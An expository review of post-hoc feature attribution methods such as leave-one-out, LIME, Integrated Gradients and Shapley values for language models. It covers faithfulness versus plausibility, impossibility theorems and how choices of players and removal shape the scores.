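# Validity of post-hoc feature attribution for language models and multi-agent systems

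## What feature attribution is and what makes an explanation faithful

Feature attribution is a family of methods for explaining a single output of a machine-learning model. Each method gives each part of the input a score, and a larger score means that the part contributed more to the output. The explanations are post-hoc, meaning they are computed after the fact for a system that was not designed to explain itself.

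A language model is a program that, given some text, calculates a probability for every token that could come next. A token is a word or a piece of a word. The model writes by picking a token, adding it to the text and calculating again. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) describes this kind of prediction as the common theme of language models from the early 1980s to the present. Output probability is the probability a model gives to a particular token or answer. An agent is a language model that works in a loop, in which it reads a task, calls a tool such as a search engine, reads the result and chooses the next step. In a multi-agent system, several agents exchange messages or pass on work to produce a joint result.

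Attribution works on any of these once someone has chosen which parts to score, such as tokens, sentences, form fields, tool calls or whole agents. The game theory term for these parts is players. A coalition is a subset of the players that stays in place while the others are removed, and a value function, written v, assigns each coalition a number. For a language model, that number might be the probability of the answer "yes" when the prompt contains only the players in the coalition.

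### Four methods

The simplest method, leave-one-out, removes one player, runs the model again and records the change. If N is the full set of players, player i scores v(N) − v(N without i). *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (Li, Monroe and Jurafsky, 2016) applied this to the words of film reviews, measuring how far each deletion changed the probability of the correct sentiment label. Deleting some words helped the model, such as "revelatory" in the negative review "flat, but with a revelatory performance by michelle williams". Leave-one-out fails when information is redundant. If two sentences in a prompt carry the same fact, deleting either one changes nothing, so both score zero.

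In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) present LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which deletes many parts of the input at once. LIME makes many copies of the input with random words missing and runs the model on each copy. It then fits a simple linear formula that predicts the model's output from which words are present, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original. The formula's coefficients are the scores. The formula is a surrogate model, meaning that it imitates the real model, but only near this one input. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear explanation if the real model is strongly non-linear even close to the input.

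Integrated Gradients deletes nothing. It needs access to the model's gradients, which measure how fast the output changes as each input number changes. A single gradient can mislead. Take a function that climbs from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and is flat afterwards. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although x is the only reason the output is 1. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, therefore add up gradients along a straight line from a neutral baseline x′ to the actual input x:

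IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here F is the model and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the example, x now gets the full score of 1. For text, where the model turns each token into a vector of numbers, the baseline can be a vector of zeros. The scores add up to F(x) − F(x′). Sundararajan and colleagues report that computing them takes 20 to 300 gradient calls.

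SHAP began as an attempt to unify such methods. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) observed that six existing methods, including LIME, explain a prediction with the same kind of formula, a base value plus one fixed amount for each part that is present. They proved that only one choice of amounts has three properties they wanted. The base value and the amounts must add up to the prediction (local accuracy). A part that is absent must get zero (missingness). If the model changes so that a part contributes at least as much as before in every combination, its amount must not fall (consistency). The amounts that meet these conditions are Shapley values, used in game theory since 1953. LIME as published does not satisfy all three properties, because Ribeiro and colleagues chose its weights by rule of thumb. With different weights on the sampled copies,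 the same regression yields Shapley values, and Lundberg and Lee named that version Kernel SHAP.

### The Shapley value

Lloyd Shapley devised the value to divide the proceeds of a joint effort. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, describes it as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". Imagine the players entering a room one at a time in random order. Each entry changes v by some amount, the player's marginal contribution. The Shapley value is the average of a player's marginal contributions over all possible orders. For n players,

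φᵢ(v) = Σ over all S not containing i of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

S is a coalition and |S| is its size. The first bracket is the probability that exactly the members of S arrive before i in a random order, and the second is what i adds by joining S.

As an example with two players, suppose a language model reads a loan application with a payslip and an employer's letter attached. Let v be the probability that the model answers "approve". This probability is 0.10 with neither attachment, 0.30 with only the payslip, 0.20 with only the letter, and 0.80 with both.

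| Order of arrival | Payslip adds | Letter adds |
|---|---|---|
| Payslip, then letter | 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20 | 0.80 − 0.30 = 0.50 |
| Letter, then payslip | 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60 | 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.40 | 0.30 |

The two values sum to 0.70, which is how much the attachments together changed the probability. Leave-one-out would give the payslip 0.60 and the letter 0.50, a total of 1.10, because each score includes the full effect that the two documents have only in combination. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) gives a minimal example in which two players who are worth 0 separately and 1 together get leave-one-out scores that sum to 2.

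Four axioms pin the Shapley value down. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, state them in their standard form, and each amounts to a promise about the scores:

- Efficiency, or completeness: the scores sum to v(N) − v(∅), the difference between having all the players and having none. Nothing is left over and nothing counts twice. With language models this needs some care, as Naudot and colleagues point out. If the model samples its answers at random and every calculation draws a fresh one, the same coalition can have two different values in the same sum, and the total can miss. Storing one result per coalition and reusing it restores the guarantee.
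- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every coalition get the same score. Position in the prompt or the name of a field earns nothing by itself.
- Null player: a player who adds nothing to any coalition gets zero.
- Linearity: if v is a weighted sum of two other value functions, the scores are the same weighted sum of the scores for those two. An attribution for the average of two answers' probabilities is therefore the average of the two attributions.

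Linearity is the least intuitive of these axioms. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) quotes a game theory textbook that calls it "mathematically convenient" and less innocent than the others. But together with the other axioms, linearity leaves only one possible answer. Any value function can be broken down into pieces, each of which contributes a fixed amount only when every member of a particular group is present. Within each piece, anyone outside the group gets zero by the null player axiom, and the members split the amount equally by symmetry and efficiency. Linearity allows these shares to be added up across the pieces. In the loan example, the payslip is worth 0.20 by itself and the letter 0.10, and the remaining 0.40 appears only when both are there. Each document gets half of that 0.40, which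 gives totals of 0.40 and 0.30, as before.

That equal split is a reasonable convention for dividing joint effects, but it means that half of the figure in "payslip: 0.40" depends on the letter, so the figure is not the effect of the payslip alone. The claim that "SHAP satisfies the axioms" often refers to Lundberg and Lee's three properties rather than the classical four, though both lists lead to the same formula once v is fixed.

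### Faithful and plausible explanations

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects what drove the model's output. Researchers had often conflated the two.

An explanation can help users without being faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that explains a model's answers by highlighting words in a text. It highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when the model is wrong. Users soon notice that sensible-looking highlights go with correct answers, and they make better decisions with the system than without it. The system would succeed in a user study, even though its highlights have no connection to how the model reached its answers.

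Developers can train one model to explain another's outputs by using explanations that people wrote. The explaining model will then produce fluent reasons whether or not those reasons played any part in the outputs. Jacovi and Goldberg's worst case is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive but unfaithful explanation of it. Kumar and colleagues describe fieldwork at a company where project managers judged a model useful based only on its list of important features. Everyone in the meeting took it as a good sign that several highly weighted features matched business intuition, but the match was evidence that the explanation was plausible, not that it was faithful.

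An explanation can be informative even when it looks odd, so grading explanations by how sensible they look can penalize informative ones. Ribeiro and colleagues ran LIME on a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out examples. LIME picked out words including "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with religion. This was consistent with the training data, where "Posting" appeared in 22% of the examples, 99% of them in the atheism class.

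Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement. People cannot tell by looking whether an explanation matches how the model works, because if they already knew that, they would not need the explanation. Comparing the highlighted words with those that human annotators marked as important also fails, because the annotations show what the model should have used, while a faithful explanation of a wrong answer should show the wrong reasons. How well users perform with an explanation is worth knowing, but on this view it measures usefulness rather than faithfulness.

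### The attention dispute

These rules came out of a debate the year before about attention. Attention, a component of most language models, gives the items in the input non-negative weights that sum to 1, and the model then uses the weighted sum of their internal representations. The weights look like importance scores and require no extra computation, so researchers had been displaying them as explanations.

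Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. They compared the weights with leave-one-out and gradient-based scores, and found that the weights often did not correlate with the gradient-based scores. They also replaced the weights in trained models, first by shuffling them and then by searching for weights that were as different as possible but left the prediction almost unchanged, which were easy to find. They argued that if a model gives the same answer whether it attends to "brilliant" or to "by", its attention weights do not show why it gave that answer.

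Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested whether attention weights identify the items most important to a model's decision. They set the weights to zero, starting with the highest, and counted how many it took to change the decision. Removing only the most attended item usually did not change it. In 10 of 16 models, for more than half of the test examples, fewer items had to be removed when they were ranked by gradient than when they were ranked by attention. They concluded that attention is a noisy guide to importance and "by no means a fail-safe indicator".

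Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied within months in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They accepted the comparison with other scores but objected to the swapped weights, because a model learns its attention weights together with its other parameters, and weights that an experimenter inserts separately for each example do not belong to any real model. They instead trained whole rival models to match the original's predictions while using very different attention weights. On film reviews, one such rival scored 0.905 on F1, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, against 0.902 for the original. But the original's weights carried information that the rival's lacked. When Wiegreffe and Pinter used each set to tell a simple word-by-word classifier which words to favour, the classifier scored 0.905 with the original's weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the rival's. In a task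 about diagnosing anaemia, however, the rival's weights did as well as the original's.

They concluded that the answer depends on what one means by explanation. Attention can supply a plausible account, and the experiments gave no reason to stop using it for that, but anyone looking for the one true link between input and output had reason to be cautious. The experiments used small text classifiers, most of them with designs that large language models have since displaced, so the results are weak evidence about current systems. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) notes that both sides had argued mainly from experiments. The debate had a lasting effect on method, because after 2019 anyone who claimed that a display explained a model could expect to be asked what test it had passed.

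Jacovi and Goldberg found that each of the tests then in use rests on an assumption. Wiegreffe and Pinter's rival models are evidence against attention only if two models that make the same predictions must also reason the same way. Tests that slightly change the input and check whether the explanation stays stable rely on the assumption that a model reasons similarly on similar inputs. Heat maps, which colour words by their scores, rely on the assumption that the parts of an input contribute independently, which Jacovi and Goldberg decline to endorse. The loan application violates that assumption, since more than half of the change in its probability came from the two documents jointly.

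They also thought it was unproductive for the field to keep finding a counterexample to each method and declaring the method unfaithful. Any explanation simpler than the model loses information, so a counterexample always exists. They proposed asking how faithful a method is for a given model, task and kind of input, and whether that is enough for the intended use. This seems right, and it means that each setting needs its own evidence. A method that succeeds on film reviews, for example, still has to be tested on loan applications.

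### What the axioms leave open

Shapley values still need this testing, even though they provably satisfy the Shapley axioms for every model. The axioms apply only after someone has chosen the value function v, including what it means to remove a player. They then guarantee a fair division of v(N) − v(∅), but they don't establish that v was the right quantity to divide or that the reader needed a division.

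Feature attributions can differ even when the model and input are fixed. Sarpong and Commey give the example of the function x₁ × x₂ at the point (1, 1). Integrated Gradients gives each input half the credit with a baseline of (0, 0), but gives x₂ all of it with a baseline of (1, 0). Both attributions are correct because they explain different comparisons. Methods with good axioms can also disagree when the baseline is the same. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a function that returns the smaller of two numbers, with inputs 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero for both. Integrated Gradients gives the first input all the credit because it is always the smaller along the straight line from the baseline to the inputs, while the Shapley value gives each input half. They call the preference between these methods "somewhat subjective", which is probably fair. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*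 (2023) proves that an irrelevant feature can even receive a higher Shapley value than a relevant one.

Kumar and colleagues give a simple example of how an attribution can divide a score fairly without being useful. A model scores people by the formula 2 − (x − 1)², where x varies around an average of 0, and the average score is also 0. Someone with x = 1 scores 2, and since x is the only input, its Shapley value is 2, which satisfies every axiom. This person wants a higher score, sees that their above-average x has a large positive value, and decides to raise x further. But 2 is the highest possible score, so any change to x will lower it.

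## Stating what the attribution is supposed to show

In Kumar and colleagues' example, the Shapley value was correct, but the decision to raise x depended on a different claim about what happens when x increases. People use attributions to support at least four kinds of claim, and different evidence would refute each.

| Claim | What would make it false |
|---|---|
| This part changed the output | Removing this part, with everything else in place, leaves the output as it was |
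| This part had no effect | Adding or removing this part changes the output for at least one coalition of the others |
| More of this would raise the output | Increasing it lowers the output or leaves it unchanged |
| The system relies on this in general | On most other inputs of the same kind, changing this part makes no difference |

Someone also has to decide how large a change counts and, for the last claim, which inputs are "of the same kind". "Changed the output" and "had no effect" can both be false of the same part. Claims about how the system reasoned require more evidence than any of these.

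### Either sentence, or both

Suppose a language model answers a question from a prompt containing two sentences, A and B. Let v be 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 otherwise. In one version of the prompt, either sentence alone is enough for the model to answer correctly, while in the other it needs both.

| | Either suffices | Both needed |
|---|---|---|
| v with neither, only A, only B, both | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 1 |
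| Shapley values of A and B | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| Leave-one-out scores of A and B | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose a model can answer from either of two sentences, A and B. Whichever sentence is added first contributes 1, and the other contributes 0. If the model instead needs both, the first contributes 0 and the second contributes 1. Each sentence comes first in half of the orders, so both have a Shapley value of 1/2 in either case. But deleting only A loses the answer only when the model needs both sentences, so a Shapley value of 1/2 for A cannot support the claim that A changed the output.

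Leave-one-out gets that claim right, but its zeros for redundant sentences could be misread as showing that neither had any effect.

*Dimensions of Power* (Naudot, Ganguly et al., 2026) treats the Shapley value and leave-one-out as answers to different questions. Weighting the coalitions differently does not necessarily distinguish the two versions. The Banzhaf value, which gives every coalition equal weight, is also 1/2 for each sentence in both. The paper also defines a score that ignores the players' identities and records the average change in v as a coalition grows by one member. This score is 1 for the first sentence added and 0 for the second when either sentence suffices, and 0 and then 1 when the model needs both. It does separate the two versions, but it could not show which sentence mattered if only one did. With two players, reporting the four values of v is probably most useful,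 since readers can calculate all of these scores from them.

### The impossibility theorems

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that a similar ambiguity affects SHAP and Integrated Gradients on a much larger scale. They treat reading an attribution as a hypothesis test. Suppose the null hypothesis is that a model's predicted chance of approving a loan rises with income near the applicant's current income, and the alternative is that the chance falls as income rises. The user sees only the attribution scores and rejects the null hypothesis with a probability h that may depend on those scores.

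Specificity is the test's lowest probability of keeping the null hypothesis across all models for which it is true. Sensitivity is its lowest probability of rejecting the null hypothesis across all models for which the alternative is true. Any rule that rejects with a fixed probability regardless of the scores, such as a coin flip, has a specificity and sensitivity that add up to 1, so a useful test needs a higher sum.

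The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. Completeness means, as before, that the scores sum to the model's output minus its average output over the baseline. Linearity is narrower here than in the Shapley axioms. If the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature must get the score it would get if its function were the whole model. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

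The theorem also needs two assumptions:

- The feature can vary continuously around its current value, and the baseline puts some weight on values outside the neighbourhood that the question is about.
- The class of possible models is rich. It includes models that behave as either hypothesis requires near the input and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size usually satisfy this.

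A case with one feature shows how the proof works. The input is x = 1 and the baseline is x = 0. One model is the straight line f(x) = x. Another rises from 0 to 1.2 as x goes from 0 to 0.8, then falls with a slope of −1, passing through 1 at x = 1. Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so completeness forces the feature's score to be 1 in each, even though a small increase in x from the input raises the first model's output and lowers the second's.

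Linearity allows the same construction with more features, since the problem reduces to the case above if the models ignore every feature except the one in question. Bilodeau and colleagues prove the general result that, for any behaviour near the input and any score, some model in the class has both. A test that uses only the scores must therefore reject some rising model and some falling model with the same probability, h. It is right about the falling model with probability h and about the rising one with probability 1 − h. Specificity and sensitivity cannot add up to more than 1, so no such test is guaranteed to do better than guessing.

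The proof is for continuous inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues write that it would also work, with more notation, for discrete inputs that take more than a few values. A sentence that is either present or absent takes only two, so their extension does not cover it. The two-sentence prompt fills part of that gap. It shows that Shapley values alone are not enough to tell whether deleting a sentence would change the answer, provided that neither version of the prompt's v can be ruled out.

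This is a worst case over a rich class of models, and a particular trained model may be far from it. Bilodeau and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence that the problem also occurs outside contrived models. The first is a calculation for the family f(x) = axⁿ − x, where a is drawn from a standard normal distribution. For a range of baselines, any complete and linear attribution at x = 1 differs in sign from the slope there between 25% and 50% of the time.

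The other is a set of experiments on eight datasets. Five were tables, on subjects such as credit approval and the origin of wines, and three were collections of small images. For each dataset they trained ten neural networks and sampled 20 test examples. To establish the ground truth, they moved one feature at a time up and down by as much as 10% of its range and recorded the output. They then checked whether attribution scores could predict if raising the feature increased the output more than lowering it, and if the output was unusually sensitive to the feature.

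SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Plain gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, did much better on some of the tabular datasets. On images, every method was close to guessing, but those results deserve less weight because each feature was a single pixel, and few people need to know what one pixel does. None of the datasets contained text.

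The impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues limits how much anyone can infer from the scores of a complete and linear attribution method when the model could be almost anything. Completeness and linearity are compatible, and SHAP and Integrated Gradients satisfy both. The word "impossibility" has encouraged a misreading, as when Sarpong and Commey summarize the result as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once. Gradients and leave-one-out are not complete, so the theorem does not cover them. Bilodeau and colleagues even prove that gradients can perfectly answer whether the output is sensitive to sufficiently small changes in a feature. They also point out that most attribution methods work correctly on linear models.

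*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) defines an explanation as informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions on other inputs that the original prediction alone would allow. The paper proves that SHAP values are uninformative if the user knows only that the model is a decision tree, but informative if the user also knows a limit on the tree's depth. Gradients are uninformative for differentiable functions in general, but informative if their size and rate of change are limited. The uninformative cases stay uninformative no matter how many explanations the user collects.

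Günther and colleagues argue that this does not make such explanations wrong or useless. They think explanations can still be useful for exploring data or debugging code, where an occasional wrong lead does little harm. For high-stakes uses, they want the explanation to come with more information, such as a bound on the model's complexity. It is hard to see what bound would be useful for a large language model. Their results are for tabular data, and they leave text to future work.

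### Zero scores and irrelevant features

A feature can have a Shapley value near zero and still affect the output, because the value is an average in which positive and negative contributions can cancel. Bilodeau and colleagues quote a study of cancer trials that instead interprets Shapley values close to zero as marking "eligibility criteria that had no effect on the hazard ratio", a measure of patients' relative risk of death.

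Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva built a broader critique around failures of this kind, beginning with *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023). They define relevance using logic. A set of features is sufficient if fixing them at their current values guarantees the output, whatever values the other features take. It is minimal if no smaller part of it is sufficient. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set. They found functions for which exact Shapley values give non-zero scores to irrelevant features, zero to relevant ones, or both.

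Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, include an example small enough to check by hand. A model has two features, each 0 or 1, and produces these outputs:

| | x₂ = 0 | x₂ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 0 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| x₁ = 1 | 1 | 1 |

The input is (1, 1) and the output is 1. Since x₁ = 1 guarantees that output, x₁ is relevant and x₂ is irrelevant. SHAP's value function averages the model's output over the possible values of any removed feature. That gives 0.75 with both features removed, 1 with only x₁ kept, 1.25 with only x₂ kept, and 1 with both kept. Adding x₁ raises the value by 0.25 if it is added first and lowers it by 0.25 if it is added second, so its Shapley value is 0 even though it determines the output. Adding x₂ raises the value by 0.5 if it is added first and leaves it unchanged if it is added second, so x₂ gets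 all the credit, a Shapley value of 0.25, even though it cannot change the output when x₁ = 1.

These are exact values, so better sampling would not help. Létoffé and colleagues also give examples with continuous models, in which small changes in the input produce only small changes in the output. So a score of zero can't establish that a part had no effect, and a positive score can't establish that it changed the output. It is much less clear how often trained models behave like this, and *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* lists the distribution of such functions as a subject for future research. Létoffé and colleagues still argue that the most significant conclusions in the many publications that rely on SHAP ought to be reassessed. Constructed examples seem too little evidence for such a broad demand, though it is fair where a conclusion rests on SHAP rankings alone.

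The critics want to keep Shapley values. *The Explanation Game* (2025) traces the flaws solely to the choice of value function, and *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) proposes replacements for it and a simple modification to the SHAP software. In the version Létoffé and colleagues describe, v is 1 for a sufficient set and 0 for any other. In the example above, this gives x₁ a score of 1 and x₂ a score of 0. In general, a feature scores zero exactly when it is irrelevant.

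Nobody has found an efficient way to compute the corrected scores exactly, and for complex models even checking whether a set of features is sufficient takes too long. The critics' software, nuSHAP, estimates the scores and, for such models, checks sufficiency only against a sample of inputs. Létoffé and colleagues compared its top five features with SHAP's on ten tabular datasets and one of handwritten digits, using a measure of overlap that runs from 0 to 1. The average overlap was 0 for the digits and 0.84 for a dataset of iris flowers, with the others in between. They describe this as "essentially no correlation", which is a more accurate description of the digits result than of the iris result. Disagreement between the two tools does not show which one is more useful.

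Nor does the repair resolve the two-sentence prompt. If v is 1 for sufficient sets, it takes the same values as before, and each sentence still gets 1/2 in both versions. Two other scores do separate the versions:

- Formal feature attribution, which *A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions* (2026) uses, is the share of minimal sufficient sets that contain the feature. Each sentence gets 1/2 when either suffices and 1 when the model needs both.
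- *Shapley Revisited* (2025), a paper on explaining the answers to database queries, includes a score that divides one unit of credit equally within each minimal sufficient set and adds up the shares. Each sentence gets 1 when either suffices and 1/2 when the model needs both.

The database score is a Shapley value whose value function counts the minimal sufficient sets inside a coalition. *Shapley Revisited* therefore describes the Shapley value as a family of measures, one for each value function.

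Requiring a guarantee may be too strict for language models. If the rest of a prompt could be anything, it could include an instruction to ignore the sentences in question, and then perhaps only the whole prompt would be sufficient. Applying this standard to text will probably require restricting what can replace the missing parts.

### Zero on average

Cancellation can occur on every input in a dataset, so averaging does not always remove it. Researchers often average the absolute SHAP values of each feature over a dataset, then discard the features with the lowest averages, assuming the model does not rely on them. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) shows that a model can depend on a feature even when this average is exactly zero. In the paper's counterexample, the data points have two features and lie on a ring.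 The model's output depends on both features, yet the SHAP value of one is zero at every point on the ring.

SHAP computes its scores by mixing feature values from different data points, which produces combinations that never occur in the data. The model's behaviour on those combinations can cancel out its real dependence on a feature. The remedy is to shuffle each column of the data table independently and compute the SHAP values on the shuffled rows. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that if a feature's SHAP values are zero across all the combinations that shuffling can produce, removing the feature does not change the model's output on those combinations. They also prove that a small average SHAP value means that removing the feature has only a small effect, and that this holds for Kernel SHAP, the commonly used approximation. The method suits a model that reads forms with fixed fields,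 but it does not apply to free text, which has no columns to shuffle.

### When an average contribution is the right quantity

The Shapley value is still useful for finding out what a feature contributes on average across different states of knowledge. In the example with two binary features, x₂ scores 0.25 because, if x₁ is still unknown, learning that x₂ = 1 raises the expected output from 0.75 to 1.25. That score is a poor guide to whether changing x₂ would change this output.

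The case for the average is clearest when a payment has to be divided. Suppose two archives must share one fee, and each supplied a document that was enough on its own to answer a question. The average gives each archive half, which is sensible. Under leave-one-out, neither archive would receive anything, because removing just one document would not change the answer.

*Multi-Resolution Attribution from Adaptive Routing State* (2026) applies the Shapley value to a pool of language models working on programming problems, where the pool succeeds if any of its members does. The Shapley ranking of the models almost matched their ranking by pass rate, with a rank correlation of 0.980. The Shapley value was therefore a good guide to how capable each model was by itself, but it would not reliably show which model could be removed without reducing the number of problems solved, because a strong model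 may solve only problems that others solve too. Computing the exact values also required every model's result on every problem, and the pass rates can be calculated directly from those results.

### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues advise practitioners to define the task concretely and then run the model as many times as it takes to answer the question. They work out the cost for one task: finding out whether the output changes by at least ε when a single feature moves within a range of width δ. They assume that the output never changes more than L times as fast as the feature. The test tries n random values in the range and reports a dependence if it finds a change in the output. It never raises a false alarm, and it detects a real dependence with a probability of

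1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and L = 1, five runs give a probability of 92%. The number of runs needed rises exponentially with the number of features that might act together. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that ten features would need roughly 20,000 runs for a probability above 90%, with the same ε, δ and L.

When the players are documents or sentences, the direct tests are simpler. In the earlier loan example, the probability of approval is 0.80 with the payslip and 0.20 without it, so one comparison shows that the payslip changed the output. To check whether a higher salary would help, one can edit the salary on the payslip and run the model again. A claim about what the model relies on in general needs the same comparisons on a sample of other applications. A claim of "no effect" takes the most runs to establish because it covers every coalition. If the model is deterministic,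 that means four runs for two sentences, 1,024 for ten, and about a billion for 30. For a 30-sentence prompt, the claim therefore has to be narrowed to the coalitions that matter for the decision at hand.

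## Setting up and computing an attribution for a language model

Direct tests and attributions both depend on three choices that together determine the value function v: which parts of the prompt count as players, what removing a player means, and how to turn the model's response into a number.

### Choosing the players

The players should be the units the claim is about. If the claim is that an applicant's salary mattered, the natural players are the fields of the application form. Free text has no obvious units, and analysts have used units ranging from paragraphs to single tokens.

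*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) traces a statement in a response back to the parts of the prompt that led the model to write it. The researchers mostly scored sentences. When they scored single words on a reading-comprehension dataset, the scores were worse at predicting the effects of removing parts of the prompt. They suggest this may be because a statement can depend on many words at once, and because words depend on one another more strongly than sentences do.

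Large units can hide detail. *TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a response that recommends a medicine based on evidence about both its benefits and its risks. Highlighting a single sentence could miss half of that evidence. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2025) divides text at several levels, from paragraphs down to words. It also lets users exclude text such as punctuation or the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions to the model. Excluded text stays in every coalition, so if the system prompt is excluded, the scores cannot show whether it decided the answer.

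How an analyst divides the text can change the scores even if the model treats the text exactly as before. Suppose either of two sentences is enough for a correct answer, so each has a Shapley value of 1/2. If the analyst splits the second sentence into halves, and the model needs both halves when the first sentence is missing, the first sentence's value rises to 2/3 and each half gets 1/6. The second sentence's total therefore falls from 1/2 to 1/3.

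### Deciding what removal means

The simplest way to remove a sentence is to delete it, but that can change the meaning of the text around it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Without the middle sentence, "He" refers to John instead of Charlie. A placeholder can keep the surrounding text in its original position. *TextGenSHAP* (Enouen, Nakhost and colleagues, 2023) replaces each removed token with a padding token, a special symbol that normally fills unused space in an input. An analyst can also substitute a reference value, such as an average salary, or have another model suggest likely substitutes and average the results.

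Sarpong and Commey set out two value functions that treat substitutes differently. The interventional one draws the removed features from a reference distribution, whatever the values of the features that remain. The conditional one draws them only from cases that match the remaining features:

v_int(S) = E[ f(x_S, X′_rest) ]  and  v_cond(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]

Here f is the model, x_S holds the actual values of the features in S, and E is an average over the reference distribution or the data. Sarpong and Commey note that the two value functions are equal only when the features are independent.

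A small example shows how much they can differ. Two features are always equal, and each is 0 or 1 with probability 1/2. The model reads only the first and outputs its value. In the case to be explained, both features are 1.

| | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| v with neither feature | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| v with only the first | 1 | 1 |
| v with only the second | 0.5 | 1 |
| v with both | 1 | 1 |
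| Shapley value of the first | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Shapley value of the second | 0 | 0.25 |

The difference comes from the third row, where only the second feature is known. The interventional calculation draws the first feature at random, so the average output is 0.5. The two features are always equal, so the conditional calculation sets the first to 1 and the output is 1.

Researchers call the interventional scores "true to the model" and the conditional scores "true to the data". An auditor who wants to know whether a lender's model uses a field needs the interventional scores, because the conditional scores can be nonzero for a field that the model doesn't use. The conditional scores suit someone asking what a field reveals about the decision, including through other fields that the model uses. However, the interventional scores depend on inputs that never occur in the data, such as a first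 feature of 0 and a second of 1.

The same problem occurs with text. If an analyst removes "York" from "New York City" and a second model fills the gap, it will probably put "York" back. The output of the model being explained will then hardly change, so "York" will score close to zero even if that model relied on it. Monteiro Paes and colleagues tried filling gaps with BERT, a small language model trained to guess missing words, and found no measurable benefit over deleting the words.

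### Prompts with holes

Removal often produces inputs unlike anything the model was trained on. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) illustrate this in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* with a model that learns from a dictionary to label single words as positive or negative. If an analyst removes each word by replacing it with a mask token, a symbol that stands for missing text, the resulting input is always a lone mask, which never appeared in the dictionary. The model's output for this input depends largely on how the developer set up training and on its parameters' random starting values, yet that output affects every word's score.

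Hase and colleagues accept that such a score correctly measures how this particular model responds when the word is missing. They object that people expect the score to reflect what the model learned from its data, but here it partly reflects chance.

They also tested how much different ways of removing tokens disrupt a model. They trained ten copies each of BERT and a similar model, RoBERTa, on two tasks: classifying film reviews and judging how two sentences are logically related. They then removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random and used the models' accuracy as a sign of how familiar the damaged inputs were. Replacing tokens with masks and blocking the model's attention to them worked best. On film reviews, deleting tokens left RoBERTa up to 4.72 percentage points less accurate than blocking attention did. Averaging over likely substitutes was regularly more than 10 points worse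 than the best method.

This ranking may not hold for current chat models. BERT and RoBERTa learned to predict masked tokens, while most chat models learned to predict the next token and have no mask token. Deleting a whole sentence from a chat model's prompt also tends to leave fairly ordinary text, unlike deleting half of the tokens at random.

A developer can build a model that discriminates against real applicants but behaves fairly on the artificial inputs that LIME and SHAP generate. Monteiro Paes and colleagues suggest that someone other than the developer should compute the explanations and be allowed many queries to the model. That would stop the developer from picking convenient removals, but the developer could still guess which removals an outsider will use.

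### Training models to handle absence

To solve this, Hase and colleagues added a copy of each training example with the same label but only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its tokens. This made the models up to 22.9 points more accurate on incomplete inputs and almost eliminated the differences between removal methods. Accuracy on complete inputs fell by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets.

*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) applies the same idea to fine-tuning. Models fine-tuned only on complete text did worse on fully masked inputs than a rule that always guesses the most common label. A model with no information should at least match that rule, so the masks themselves were distorting its predictions. Fine-tuning on both masked and complete text fixed this without hurting ordinary performance, though it took about twice as many passes through the data.

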